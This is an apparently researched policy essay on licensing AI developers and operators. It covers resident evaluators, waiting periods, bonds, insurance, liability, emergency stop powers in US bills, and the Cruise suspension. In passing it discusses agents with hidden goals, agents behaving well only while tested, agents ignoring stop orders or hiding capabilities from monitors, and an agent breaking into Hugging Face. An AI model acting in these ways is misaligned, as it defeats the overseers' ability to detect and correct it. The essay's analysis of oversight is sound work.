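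Anthropic is already trying this with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted material.

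The evaluators can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Without customer data, they can judge Anthropic's conduct but learn little about what operators do with its agents. Other evaluators get less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers work on narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

A separate METR report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much redaction can remove. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development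 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a fair reason to keep the details from competitors, but not from a regulator with a duty of secrecy. A licence condition could require the developer to give officials the unredacted report.

Six people is also a very small team. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objects that large banks have teams of resident examiners, so the comparison with banking counts against Anthropic. Even large teams can look in the wrong place. In 2012, about 110 staff from two regulators worked inside JPMorgan Chase, but none worked in the unit whose trades lost about $6 billion that year.

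Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill may also soften what they publish. METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies' safety in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier pilot covering several developers. Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own evaluators, but the Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors suggests that the authority should assign evaluators and pay them from a common fund.

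### A waiting period before the next model

A new model with a hidden flaw could pass it on to the successor it helps build before anyone finds the flaw. Amodei proposes a wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, for every significantly more capable model. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially, and safety and security work would probably get narrow exceptions. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

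The wait matters more as AI speeds up research. Suppose a developer uses each model to help build the next and takes 120 days per model, so it produces about three generations a year. A 60-day wait reduces this to two. If AI later cuts the building time to 30 days, the developer could produce 12 generations a year without a wait but only four with one. Even if building took no time, a 60-day wait would limit the developer to about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait to about four.

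Four generations a year may still be dangerous. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, called the proposed periods "too fast" and said that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams. In the same report, two researchers at the AI Futures Project argued that nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers, so case-by-case regulation could let companies continue dangerously with official approval.

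The second criticism also applies to the wait, because 90 days of study may not reveal a hidden goal. But the wait would give outsiders time to find ordinary faults, and officials could extend it if they found something worrying. The SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth would go further.

A developer could evade the rule by improving its models in small steps. If "significantly more capable" meant at least 10% better than the previous model, ten successive models, each 5% better than the one before, would never trigger a wait, yet the tenth would be 63% better than the starting point. Officials should compare each new model with the last one that completed a waiting period.

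Resident evaluators would also have to find out whether the developer was obeying the waiting period. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, objected to Amodei's September plan on the grounds that a data centre training a successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. The evaluators could check which models the engineers were using, so the waiting period depends heavily on them.

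Anthropic plans to try a voluntary wait of 14 days, according to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require. Amodei wrote that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If only one company waited 90 days, it could lose most of its lead, which is a good reason to put the same wait in every licence.

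### Bonds

A bond is money that a licence holder deposits, or that someone else guarantees, and that the holder forfeits for breaking the rules. Suppose an operator could gain $2 million by misusing an agent, and the authority has a one-in-four chance of catching it. If the operator keeps the gain either way, its expected profit is

$2 million − ¼ × bond

A bond of more than $8 million makes the operator's expected profit from misuse negative, so the operator does better by behaving. In general, the bond must exceed the gain from misuse divided by the chance of detection.

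The other kinds of condition reduce the bond needed. If better logs raise the chance of detection to one in two, the bond only has to exceed $4 million. If a spending limit also cuts the possible gain to $100,000, the bond only has to exceed $200,000. A smaller bond matters to honest firms because tying up $8 million at an interest rate of 5% costs $400,000 a year, far more than the wholesaler could afford.

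The calculation assumes that the operator chooses the harm and profits from it. If the purchasing agent attacks a stranger's computer without being told to, the wholesaler neither chose the attack nor gains from it. The wholesaler may supervise the agent more carefully for fear of losing the bond, but it can't take precautions against a danger it doesn't know about.

A bond large enough to deter misuse may still be far too small to compensate the victims. If misuse earns the operator $2 million but causes $500 million of damage, an $8 million bond covers 1.6% of the damage. The operator also has no financial reason to prevent the part of an accidental loss that exceeds its bond and other assets.

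Bonds can also fail to deter firms close to bankruptcy. Suppose a firm has posted an $8 million bond and its debts exceed its other assets by $10 million. If it closes honestly, the returned bond goes to its creditors and the owners get nothing. The owners also get nothing if the firm forfeits the bond through misuse, so the bond gives them no reason to avoid it. An attacker who wants to cause harm for its own sake may treat the bond as part of the cost of the attack.

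Governments once used bonds to control privateers, private ships authorised by a letter of marque to capture enemy merchant ships in wartime. No official could watch the crew at sea. Under an American law of 1812, the owners and captain had to give a bond of $5,000, or $10,000 if the ship carried more than 150 men, with at least two guarantors who had no stake in the ship. The bond covered damage from unlawful captures and breaches of American law and treaties. The captain also had to keep a daily journal and hand it in on returning to port.

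One captured cargo could be worth many times the bond, so the bond alone would often have been too small to deter unlawful captures. Prize courts added a stronger control, since a privateer had no right to sell a captured ship until a court had ruled the capture lawful. The judge examined the ship's papers and its crew's testimony, and could return the ship and order the privateer to pay damages. Nobody had to prove the captain's motives, because an unlawful capture earned the privateer nothing if the court ruled correctly.

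An AI authority could copy prize courts by delaying the reward. For example, a company whose agent negotiates debt settlements might have to leave its commission in a blocked account for 60 days, during which customers could complain. This would directly reduce the gain from misuse. But a prize court had no control over captures that the crew never reported, and few harms from agents are as easy to reverse as the capture of a ship.

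### Insurance for rockets, reactors and agents

Insurance can pay for harm that the operator did not intend. American law requires companies that launch rockets to have insurance, or enough money of their own, to cover the "maximum probable loss" to other people. According to the FAA's *Financial Responsibility*, they can meet this requirement with reserves, money in escrow or an insurance policy, but the maximum probable loss is not the maximum possible loss.

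The required cover for other people's losses is capped at $500 million or the most that the world market offers at a reasonable price, whichever is less, according to the eCFR. The government may pay claims of up to $1.5 billion above the required cover, adjusted for inflation since 1989. It may not pay for harm from the licence holder's wilful misconduct, according to vLex's *51 U.S.C. § 50915*.

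The FAA can calculate the maximum probable loss from a launch because it can estimate where debris would fall and how many people live there. Its rules count losses to the public that have at least a one in ten million chance of happening. By the 3/*n* rule, a tester would need about 30 million trials without a failure to show that an AI agent's failure rate is below this level. An authority could apply the same rules to AI, but its figure for the maximum probable loss would be mostly a guess.

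The nuclear industry covers larger losses by sharing them. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each American nuclear power site carries $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. With about 95 reactors, the total is more than $15 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care how safely the others run their plants.

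A similar pool for five frontier developers would need about $3 billion from each to reach $15 billion. A developer that caused an accident would pay only a fifth of the cost, so it would have less reason to be careful, but its four competitors would have a reason to monitor it. Developers would find it difficult to monitor each other because they keep their methods secret from competitors. They might accept a shared inspector instead.

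The private market can't yet provide cover on this scale. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, sells a policy for errors by AI models with a limit of $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The chief executive of an AI insurer told the paper that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it doesn't exist. Some people in the industry want the government to pay losses above a certain level. If $50 million were the most a developer could buy, a rule like the one for rockets would cover only a tenth of a $500 million loss, and a rule that required cover for the full loss would effectively be a ban because no developer could meet it.

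Small operators have better prospects of getting insurance. From 1 January 2027, the insurer Cowbell plans to sell a policy to small and medium-sized American businesses that use agents. The policy covers agents that exceed their authority or act without a required approval, and may also cover misdirected payments, according to the National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. The wholesaler could probably meet a licence condition with a policy like this.

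An operator's existing insurance might not cover harm caused by its AI agent. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by a British law firm, explains that ordinary cyber insurance may pay the victim of an agent's attack but won't automatically cover the operator's liability for it. Insurance for professional errors generally requires a wrongful act by the operator, which may be hard to identify if the agent acted on its own. A consultant interviewed in Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (2026) also says that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding it. A licensing authority should therefore read the operator's policy, not just ask whether it has one.

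Insurers may also do some of the authority's checking. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* reports that they are starting to distinguish supervised agents from fully autonomous ones. It suggests that they ask whether a named person is accountable for each system and what stops an agent from reaching data outside its task. An insurer that charges careless firms more gives them a reason to improve, and it loses money if it misjudges them. But insurers have little data on rare disasters, and policies usually exclude deliberate harm by the insured firm, so the victims of a dishonest operator might need the bond.

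### Strict liability

Under ordinary negligence law, victims have to show that a company failed to take reasonable care, and the company usually holds the evidence. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm however careful it was, so a court doesn't have to work out why the agent acted as it did or what the developer intended.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm, and victims would have a 30% chance of proving negligence. The developer's expected payments are $3 million a year under negligence law and $10 million under strict liability. A developer that considers only these payments would spend $5 million a year to eliminate the risk under strict liability but not under negligence law.

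In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, published a model bill on these lines. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, which it defines as any of the following, in one event or over 12 months:

- at least 100 deaths
- at least 500 serious injuries
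- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- at least $1 billion of property damage

The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and powerful enough to cause such harm. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own. If several frontier developers had contributed to the model, victims could recover the full amount from any of them. Contracts that shift the cost to customers would be void, and state attorneys general could also seek penalties.

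The bill would exempt operators. The wholesaler would still face ordinary lawsuits, but the bill would do little to directly address its competence or intentions. The bill would give developers a strong reason to choose their customers carefully, since they might have to pay for a catastrophe that a customer caused. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

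Victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm. A disaster that caused $900 million in property damage and few injuries would fall under ordinary law unless it disrupted critical infrastructure. Liability rules also cannot make a company pay more than it has.

Amodei prefers to hold companies liable only if they fail to take reasonable care, and to divide responsibility according to fault. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he adds that obeying AI regulations should not protect a company from lawsuits and that liability alone is not enough. His rule is fairer to a careful developer that has bad luck, but the institute's rule seems better for catastrophes because victims probably couldn't prove what happened inside the company.

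### Authority that follows the evidence

A licence can let an agent's limits change over time. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a system that raises and lowers these limits as the evidence changes. The person responsible for the agent sets a ceiling that the system can never exceed. The system tracks the evidence for the agent's current powers and counts only valid evidence relevant to present conditions. A written policy turns that evidence into a limit.

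When the developer retrains the purchasing agent's model, for example, the limit falls until new test results are available. It could also fall when the agent hasn't changed. If the wholesaler tested the agent while prices were stable and the price of steel then doubles, the tests may be of little use in predicting how the agent will negotiate.

Approvals granted before a limit is reduced need separate treatment. Suppose an agent gets approval for a $9,000 order, but the limit drops to $5,000 after an incident while the order is still in a queue. Under Shajari's design, the system numbers each change of authority and attaches the current number to every approval it grants. If the order carries number 41 and the current number is 42, the payment system rejects the order and the agent has to request approval again.

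Shajari tested the design in one prototype, a trading agent connected to a simulated broker. The prototype rejected outdated orders as intended, but the test does not show that the design prevents harm in other kinds of work. The system must also detect changes, and the agent must not be able to edit the evidence or the policy.

An authority would need a rule for setting an agent's order limit from its record. It could, for example, cap the expected loss at $10 per order. After 300 orders without a failure, the 3/*n* rule puts the failure rate below 1%, so the limit would be $1,000 per order. After 3,000 orders without a failure, it would be $10,000. One failure in those 3,000 orders would reduce the limit to about $6,300, and retraining the agent would restart the count from zero. This assumes that a failed order loses its full value and that future orders resemble past ones.

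A dishonest operator could exploit this by placing 3,000 honest orders, making a normal profit on them, and then stealing as much as the new limit allows. A contributor known as Jia Tan did something similar to XZ Utils, a free compression tool that many computers use. Jia Tan did useful work on it for more than two years, became one of its maintainers, and in early 2024 added a hidden way to break into computers. A Microsoft engineer found it within weeks, after noticing that logins were taking about half a second too long.

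The ceiling limits what such a person can gain. If the ceiling is $10,000 per order and the agent can place 20 orders before anyone checks, the final theft is at most $200,000. With a one-in-four chance of detection, a bond of more than $800,000 would make even that theft unprofitable. The bond should therefore increase with the ceiling.

A bond gives an agent with a hidden goal no reason to behave, and such an agent might also act well for years while people are watching. If an agent could cause a catastrophe, the authority would have to cap its powers at a level where their worst use on any day would be tolerable, however good the agent's record.

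## Suspending and revoking a licence

If the wholesaler's agent bypasses its limits, or the wholesaler lied to get its licence, the authority may have to withdraw permission. An emergency stop halts the agent while officials investigate. A suspension lasts until the holder fixes the problem. Revocation ends the licence, and the holder has to apply again from the beginning, if the law allows. If officials refuse to renew a licence, it expires at the end of its term. The table gives a typical arrangement.

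| Withdrawal | What someone has to show | Who decides | How fast | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Officials show reason to suspect serious, imminent harm | One senior official | Hours | Within days, after the stop |
| Suspension | Officials show a probable danger or breach | The authority | Days or weeks | A hearing, then a court |
| Revocation | Officials prove a serious breach, or a danger the holder can't fix | The authority, after a hearing | Months | A full appeal to a court |
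| Refusal to renew | The holder shows that it still passes the test | The authority | By the expiry date | A court reviews the reasons |

In the United States, a federal agency must normally give a licence holder written notice and a chance to correct the violation before suspending or revoking the licence. It can skip both if the violation was wilful or if public safety requires it. A holder that applies for renewal on time keeps its old licence until the agency decides, so officials can't close a business by ignoring its application.

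Refusing to renew a licence is the easiest option when officials distrust a company but can prove nothing, because the company has to make the case for renewal. With one-year licences, officials would wait at most a year for that opportunity, compared with up to ten years under Jayapal's charters. But a company that could lose its licence at each annual renewal has less reason to spend money on precautions that take several years to pay off.

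A licence can be withdrawn even when its holder has done nothing wrong. The FRONTIER Act would require officials to revoke a verifier's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. An agent can likewise become dangerous through no fault of its operator, for example when criminals discover a new way to trick it.

### How much proof to wait for

An official who waits for proof that an agent is dangerous may act too late, and one who acts on suspicion will sometimes stop a safe agent. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is dangerous, *H* the harm that a stop would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of stopping it if it is safe. Stopping is better if

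*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which means that *p* must exceed *C*/(*C* + *H*). If the harm and the cost are equal, the official should stop the agent when it is more likely than not to be dangerous, which is the usual standard of proof in civil courts. If the harm is $1 billion and a one-day stop costs $10 million, a probability of 1% is enough.

An official who stopped 50 agents, each with a 2% chance of being dangerous, would on average stop 49 safe ones and one dangerous one. Stopping the safe ones would cost $490 million, and stopping the dangerous one would save $1 billion. The policy would be right, but 49 companies would have a reasonable complaint, and officials might become too afraid to stop agents long before the fiftieth case.

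The answer also depends on how long officials need to find and remove the danger. If they need 45 days, the stop costs $450 million and makes sense only if *p* is above 31%. If they need 135 days, *p* must be above 57%. A law can therefore let officials order a stop on weak evidence, as long as it requires stronger evidence to continue the stop.

Investigators may never find the stronger evidence when the case involves an AI agent. If they have found nothing after 45 days, the agent may be safe, or it may have recognised their tests and behaved well during them. The law has to specify whether the agent restarts in that situation.

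### Emergency powers in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if only its developer uses it. The Secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, and could skip the usual warning if there was no time for one. This order would last at most 45 days, after which a suspended agent would restart unless the Secretary had made a formal finding.

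The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request and show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it repeatedly, but each renewal would require a new finding based on the facts at that time. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

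No court could review the provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. A developer could therefore lose 45 days of business before a judge looked at the evidence. The department that stopped the model would also run the hearing. In return, the Secretary couldn't issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

The threshold may be lower than it sounds, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, this could include a present risk of a catastrophe that is still years away, though a court might well read "imminent" more strictly.

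The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, takes a different approach. It covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices, and if a company that offers it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut down the system. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order it to do so after a "covered incident", in which the system does one of these things outside a test:

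- interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage through unintended conduct
- hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- escapes control, which includes pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

Under this bill, officials could act on a small incident, but only after it had happened. The last item is so broad that it might cover an agent padding its orders. Developers are protected mainly by the requirement that any order officials issue be proportionate to the incident. Proving that a system hid an "intention" would also be very hard, so officials would probably rely on hidden actions, which leave records.

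Under the Kill Switch Act, the company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. The same deadlines apply when American pilots lose their certificates under an emergency order, but their petitions go to an independent board. The company's petition would go to the department that gave the order, though the company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order. The fine for defying an order would be up to $20 million a day, so a company with the minimum $500 million in revenue could owe all of it after 25 days.

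Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agent had broken into Hugging Face, but the bill has a serious gap because it would not cover that kind of intrusion. The intrusion began in an internal test of an unreleased model, and the bill excludes tests and covers only systems that companies offer to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill was still in committee in late November, and Lieu wanted it passed before the new Congress begins in January.

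### Anthropic's draft

Under the draft bill that Anthropic circulated, only a federal judge in Washington, D.C., could stop a model, and only at the Commerce Department's request. According to CNA, the department would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model evading its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

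| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stops the model | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | Federal judge |
| What they must find | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already happened | Foreseeable, imminent risk of very large harm |
| When a court can review the evidence | After a final order, up to 45 days later | Once the Secretary has issued the order | Before the stop |
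| Reaches internal use | Yes | Not for unreleased models | Yes |

The judge would decide without deferring to the department or the outside evaluators, and would have to consider how stopping the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. According to Hashim, Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, objected that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model running. In a post quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Calvin called the overall standard an "absurdly high bar". He noted that the department would also have to explain why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, and that the draft appears to stop states from suspending models themselves.

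Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI also found the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but he gave the best argument for its caution, which is that a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse an emergency power. Anthropic had reason to worry about this, since export controls had forced it to disable two models in June.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but that the bar for using it can't be so high that nobody ever does. Anthropic wants courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with dangerous workplaces. He also said it was probably time to reconsider the damage and injury thresholds, which came from California law.

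Cimino also said that the draft wouldn't replace export controls or other national security powers. CNA reports that the draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. Both could be true if the bar covered only orders based on catastrophic risk, as a similar clause in the FRONTIER Act does.

thezvi replies that a government has to stop a dangerous model first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. He points out that a court can restrain a dangerous workplace without notifying the employer, so Anthropic's own comparison supports a faster stop.

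The critics are right about the first few days. Judges can act within hours, but they would need evidence that officials may not have yet. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The draft requires only a risk of such harm, but the department would have to persuade a judge of that risk using much smaller events. Bullock's worry about abuse is a better argument for limiting how long an official can stop a model without a judge's approval. In American courts, a restraining order issued without notice usually expires within 14 days unless a judge extends it. A statute could give the Secretary the same 14 days and require a judge's approval after that.

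### How California stopped Cruise

California's suspension of Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, shows how a regulator can act when it can't settle whether a machine is safe. On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

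Cruise met the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. According to the California DMV's suspension order (2023), the video officials saw ended when the taxi first stopped, and Cruise didn't mention that the taxi had moved again. The department learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to test and deploy cars without drivers, with immediate effect.

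The order gave two main reasons. The taxi's behaviour indicated that Cruise's cars "may lack the ability" to respond safely when a pedestrian is involved, and Cruise's omission had made it harder for the department to judge their safety. The first reason is worded cautiously. Cruise had argued that its cars crashed less often than human drivers, and one accident couldn't settle whether that was true. But the department could judge the omission by comparing what Cruise had told it with the recording.

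Even the omission was partly in dispute. A law firm that Cruise hired interviewed 88 people and found that the evidence didn't establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. According to Cruise, the firm concluded that staff had played, or tried to play, the full video at the meetings but hadn't pointed out the dragging. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that bad internet connections may explain some of what officials missed. Smith thinks Cruise's worst conduct was towards the public, because the company decided not to correct its first, incomplete statement.

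The written record was clearer. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes a report to the federal road safety regulator that left out the dragging. Cruise gave the regulator the full video the same day, but didn't correct the omission in a later report. In November 2024 it admitted the offence and agreed to pay $500,000. An AI authority should similarly require operators to report each serious incident in writing and correct any errors promptly, so that a case about candour doesn't depend on what people remember from a video call.

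Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. California's utilities regulator fined the company the maximum of $112,500, or $7,500 a day, for withholding information for 15 days, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Fined $112,500 for Self-Driving Taxi Accident Response* (2024). After the suspension, Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide, its chief executive resigned, it dismissed nearly a quarter of its staff, and it never got the driverless permits back.

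General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxi business in December 2024, after losing billions of dollars on it, according to KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis*. The suspension wasn't the only cause, as GM also cited growing competition and the time and money it would need to expand (Fortune, 2024).

California's suspension of Cruise's permits had no end date. According to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), Cruise had to satisfy the department before it could get them back. The cars therefore stayed off the road while doubts remained, whereas under the FRONTIER Act a model would go back into use if doubts were unresolved. California's rule protects the public better when nobody can prove that a system is safe or dangerous, but it gives officials more power over a company they dislike.

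The California DMV let Cruise continue testing with a safety driver, so it stopped only the riskiest activity. Rules it adopted in April 2026 add milder options, allowing it to limit the size of a company's fleet and the places, speeds and weather in which the cars operate. An AI authority could similarly remove an agent's access to payments but let it continue comparing prices.

### Stopping an agent halfway through its work

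Closing an AI agent's program may not stop its activity the way parking stops a driverless taxi. A wholesaler's agent, for example, may have bank passwords, scheduled payments, copies of itself and tasks it has handed to other companies' agents. If the authority revokes the wholesaler's licence and the wholesaler merely closes the program, the passwords could still work and much of the activity could continue.

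The Kill Switch Act covers part of the problem. After an emergency order, the developer would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell operators and users how the order affects them, and confirm that it has complied, which officials would then check. The FRONTIER Act has no rule about telling operators, and the Secretary would not have to publish an order until it was final, so a hospital might not learn for weeks why its agent had stopped. The FRONTIER Act does deal better with disguised copies, because its orders would normally cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on the original model's outputs.

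Neither bill requires a bank to cancel the agent's password. The agent could also switch models, and could be working again within seconds if the wholesaler's software sends requests to a second developer whenever the first fails to respond. An order against an operator should therefore go to the banks and other services the agent uses, as well as to the developers of its models, although no order can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

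A suspension needs to take effect quickly because agents work quickly. If an agent and its 17 copies each place one order a minute, a ten-minute delay allows 180 more orders. The authority could require a practice stop every year and measure the time until the last payment. Cutting off access from outside is safer than telling the agent to stop, because an agent with a hidden goal might ignore the instruction.

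Stopping an agent suddenly can also do harm. A wholesaler's agent might order the same 500 saucepans from two suppliers, planning to cancel the more expensive order an hour later. If officials stop it in between, the wholesaler pays for both. A hospital's agent might be stopped after it has cancelled one drug but before it has ordered the replacement. Operators therefore need a list of unfinished tasks, stored outside the agent, so that a person can complete or reverse them. Unless the danger is immediate, the authority can first forbid new tasks and give staff a few hours to deal with the old ones.

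Other companies' agents may not know that the wholesaler has lost its licence. They should have to check its status when they accept the job and again before any costly step, such as shipping goods.

### Licence holders that are too important to stop

Few people depended on Cruise's taxis, which made the company easy to suspend. A developer whose model runs in hundreds of hospitals would be much harder to suspend. In the earlier example, a one-day stop cost $10 million and was justified if the chance of $1 billion in harm was above 1%. If hospitals have no backup and the stop costs $500 million, the chance has to be above 33%. Officials would then be right to tolerate a danger that would otherwise justify an immediate stop.

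If a developer can tell that officials will hardly ever revoke its licence, the threat of revocation gives it little reason to behave. The developer even gains some protection against revocation by making its customers more dependent on it.

In 2002 an American jury convicted Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, of obstructing an investigation into its client Enron. The firm gave up its licences to audit public companies and collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. That August another of the large firms, KPMG, admitted helping clients to evade taxes. Prosecutors let it avoid a trial by paying $456 million and accepting a monitor. Many observers thought the prosecutors didn't want to reduce the number of large auditors from four to three. With so few frontier developers, an AI authority could face the same choice.

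A threat to suspend a licence is more believable when customers have a backup. The Kill Switch Act would have officials consider requiring a way to move customers to another system or an earlier version of the same model. An earlier version is quick to install but may share the flaw, so a hospital would be safer with a different developer's model or with staff who can do the work themselves. Either backup is useful only if the hospital practises switching to it. A developer has little reason to pay for backups that make it easier to punish, so the authority should make them a licence condition before any hospital comes to depend on the model.

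Banking regulators have another solution. When an American bank fails, the government can remove its managers and keep its branches open, so the owners lose the business without cutting off the customers. An AI authority with the same power could put a temporary manager in charge of a dishonest developer and keep its models running under tight limits. But if a model is dangerous, the manager would still have to switch it off, and the hospitals that rely on it would need their backups.

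## Who falls outside the licence

Officials can suspend a company's licence only if the company needed one, and a licence protects the public only if unlicensed agents are rare or weak. Suppose 100 operators would misuse a powerful agent, each causing the same harm, and a licensing scheme keeps 90 of them from getting one. If those 90 give up, the harm falls by 90%. If they all switch to unlicensed agents that can do three-quarters as much damage, the harm falls by only 22.5%.

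### What the thresholds measure

American laws and bills mostly use three numbers to decide whom they cover:

- **10^26 training operations**, the amount of arithmetic that went into training the model
- **$500 million in revenue**, the commercial success of the developer or, in some bills, of a single system
- **$100 million in training cost**, the same arithmetic priced at what cloud companies charge for it

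None of them measures danger. Training computation is the most practical of the three, because a developer knows the figure before training starts and an inspector can check it against the bills. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, gives a common rule of thumb, which is six operations for each of the model's parameters and each token (roughly a word or part of one) in its training data. Llama 3.1, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens:

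6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25

That is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and below the American one.

Maldonado argues in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that these numbers have no strong technical basis. The Biden administration chose 10^26 in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A fixed threshold therefore covers a growing number of ordinary models.

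A licensing threshold based on training computation also misses more of the dangerous models as training methods improve. If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year, then in just over two years developers will be able to match a model that takes 10^27 operations to train today using fewer than 10^26.

A threshold in dollars has the further weakness that a model can fall below it just because computing gets cheaper. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training with 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. If the rent halves, the same training costs about $70 million, and a threshold between those two figures no longer covers the model, although it is exactly as capable.

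Developers can also build on work that somebody else paid for. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as well as the original training, toward a model's training total, according to the text of SB 53 on the legal site CounselStack. But in distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one's answers, and its total would probably not include the larger model's training. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models and had a $100 million cost test, but Maldonado notes that the state dropped both in March 2026 to match California.

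Revenue shows who can afford to comply, but the figure can be out of date. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer whose revenue rises from $400 million in 2026 to $4 billion in 2027 would not face the stricter duties until 2028.

Any threshold will become outdated, so officials need a way to change it. The European Commission can amend its threshold when training becomes more efficient. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. This is a mistake, because more efficient training is a reason to lower them.

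Maldonado wants the Commerce Department's testing centre to define frontier models by their abilities instead. That definition would track the danger more closely, but a developer would learn whether the law covers a model only after training it, and the model might hide its abilities during the tests. For now, LawAI prefers computing thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer. A law could use both computing and abilities as triggers, so that either a large training run or a worrying test result brings a model under the licence.

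### Limits on sequences of actions

Much of an agent's ability comes from the computation it uses while working on a task. Suppose a small model has a 1% chance of breaking into a system on each independent attempt. In 300 attempts, it has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, although the amount of computation used to train it hasn't changed.

Osogami, a researcher at IBM, rejects a limit on this run-time computation because several operators can run the same agent in parallel without knowing about each other. An agent can also store its results and use them later, so it is unclear where one run ends. An agent that keeps learning can train itself to do in one step what used to take long reasoning. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an analysis of the EU's AI Act, adds that giving an agent new tools often creates new risks without increasing legal duties.

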